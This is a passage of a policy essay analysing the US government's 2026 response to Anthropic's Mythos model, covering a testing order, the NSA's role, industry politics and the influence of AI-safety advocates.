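The administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic before Mythos. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, the first American firm to receive that label. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute told Politico that the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (reproduced in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

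The quarrel helps to explain the restriction of 12 June, which applied to one company because of a weakness that it said others shared. It does little to explain the order of 2 June, which applies equally to all developers and which Anthropic welcomed. The quarrel had a clearer effect on a security memorandum that Trump issued three days after that order, which directs agencies to stop suppliers from restricting how the government uses their AI.

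The *New York Times* reported that officials also worried about the political damage if a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack happened while they were in office. That motive is convincing for a government that had made a show of removing safeguards. But it depends on Mythos, since the same officials had not been visibly worried a few months earlier.

The security agencies also had their own reason to want access, which was to use the models themselves. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign targets, according to Chatham House, and early access is valuable to an agency that both attacks and defends computer networks. These agencies appear to have had a large say in the order, which lets the NSA decide which models qualify, keeps the tests secret and covers only hacking. The agencies' desire to use the models would have led to much of this even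 if nobody in government had thought of it as safety policy.

Trump's own supporters also pressed him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, who joined more than 60 allies in a letter days before the cancelled ceremony asking him to make testing compulsory. He did not, but the letter made it harder to present the order as a project of the left. It would help to know whether safety groups organised the letter, because that would mean they had found a way to reach the president through people he trusted.

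### Whether a company's decision can count as an event

Mythos came from a company that was asking for regulation, whereas a focusing event is supposed to come from outside politics. On 10 June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and used Mythos as his chief example of the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the whole episode on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Thierer criticised the government's response but agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature".

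British tests confirmed that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were real. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched them, according to Axios, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Governments would therefore have faced similar abilities a month or so later even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

Anthropic chose to make the announcement, so officials heard about the danger from the model's maker before anyone had used the model to do serious harm. Another company might have released the same model with a few filters and a blog post, and officials might have learned what it could do from a security researcher or a criminal. An attack would have been a much stronger shock than an announcement and would probably have led to a harsher response, while a quiet release with no major incident afterward might have led to no response.

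Mythos was therefore both a shock and a lab statement, and the statement was unusually credible because Anthropic gave up sales to make it. But Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to, since a firm that is short of chips loses less by limiting access. The White House doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied.

Whether advocates deserve some of the credit depends on how far back we look. The announcement would probably still have happened without any advocates from 2023 onward. It is doubtful that it would have happened without the earlier ones, because Anthropic's first large investors included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy. A company without such backers would have been less likely to hold back a finished product.

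### The argument from prepared ground

Some advocates accept that shocks prompt governments to act, but claim credit for the preparation. They argue that a crisis changes policy only where somebody has already trained staff, tested methods and written drafts that officials can use. By this reasoning, the work of 2023 proved useful in 2026, even where its first results had been cancelled.

Britain is their best example. Its institute had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out. The institute published its results in a week. A new team would have needed months to build those tests, and a score of 73% would have meant little without earlier results to compare it with.

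The European Union had a binding law but was less ready, and that spring it did worse than a voluntary body with experienced staff. The Commission's powers to inspect models did not begin until August 2026, and its AI Office was still hiring. The Commission did not agree with Anthropic on access to Mythos until 1 June, and it lost that access less than two weeks later when Washington imposed its restriction.

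Only part of the earlier groundwork survived in the United States. CAISI still existed and had kept its agreements, but Trump had cancelled the channel through which companies reported their test results, and nothing had replaced it. On 26 May, while the order was still in doubt, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without a settled process the country would meet the next AI cyber threat with whatever "a White House under immense political pressure can cook up in short order". Seventeen days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including allies who were using the models for defence, from accessing two models. It then spent eighteen days reversing the ban.

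The order existed by then but did not prevent this, because its framework was still two months from completion. The episode supports a more modest version of the argument, in which preparation affected how quickly a government understood the problem and how clumsily it responded. Policy could change without preparation, since Washington acted on Mythos with or without it.

The administration also did not make full use of the preparation it had. The May draft left the commerce secretary off the list of people to consult, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The signed order made the department an adviser but left the decisive tests to the NSA, an agency that the campaigns of 2023 had no part in building.

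### Existence, timing, content and durability in 2026

Advocates were active throughout these two years. Before the shock, the federal government repealed rules and kept a small testing centre. After it, the government issued an order within eight weeks. The difference must be due mainly to the shock, since neither the president nor the advocates had changed. But we can't observe how the government would have responded to the shock without the advocates.

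Trump's White House comes fairly close, however. Officials welcomed the drafts RAND sent them in 2023, but in 2026 an order was nearly dropped because someone associated it with "doomers". Safety groups can't have had much direct influence on people who talked about them that way, yet those people still decided that the government should see powerful models early. The NSA, the Treasury and several AI companies were in favour, so some kind of federal review would very probably have come about in 2026 even without any organised advocacy since 2023. I am less confident that Biden's reporting duty would have come about without advocacy, because no agency or company was asking for it.

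The government also responded faster to this shock than to the last one. Biden signed his order 334 days after the release of ChatGPT, and Trump signed his 56 days after the Mythos announcement. This is partly because Trump's order is much shorter and because Mythos posed an obvious threat, whereas ChatGPT had mostly written essays. Officials also did not have to invent the idea of testing a model before release, so advocates may have indirectly saved the government some weeks. Sacks and the industry caused the only delay that can be dated, the twelve days between the cancelled ceremony and the signing.

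The policies of 2023 and 2026 differ most in content. The parts of Biden's 2023 order most likely to have come from advocates, the compute threshold and the reports on computing clusters, did not return in 2026. Trump's order selects models by what they can do, regardless of how much computation went into them. Amodei's proposal of 10 June covered hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research, while the order covers only hacking. The closest outside precedent for the order's review period was an article by Frazier and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, neither of whom worked for a safety organisation. They had suggested giving the government time to "kick the tires" of a new model.

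The new arrangements are about as fragile as the old ones. A later president can revoke the June order in a day, companies can leave the framework when they like, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone is following it because the text is secret. The testing centre lost its director in July after three months, although Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quotes an official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The arrangements are protected because the security agencies now rely on early access, whereas they did not rely on the reports Biden collected. Congress could also make the centre permanent, and a text that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would establish it by law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.
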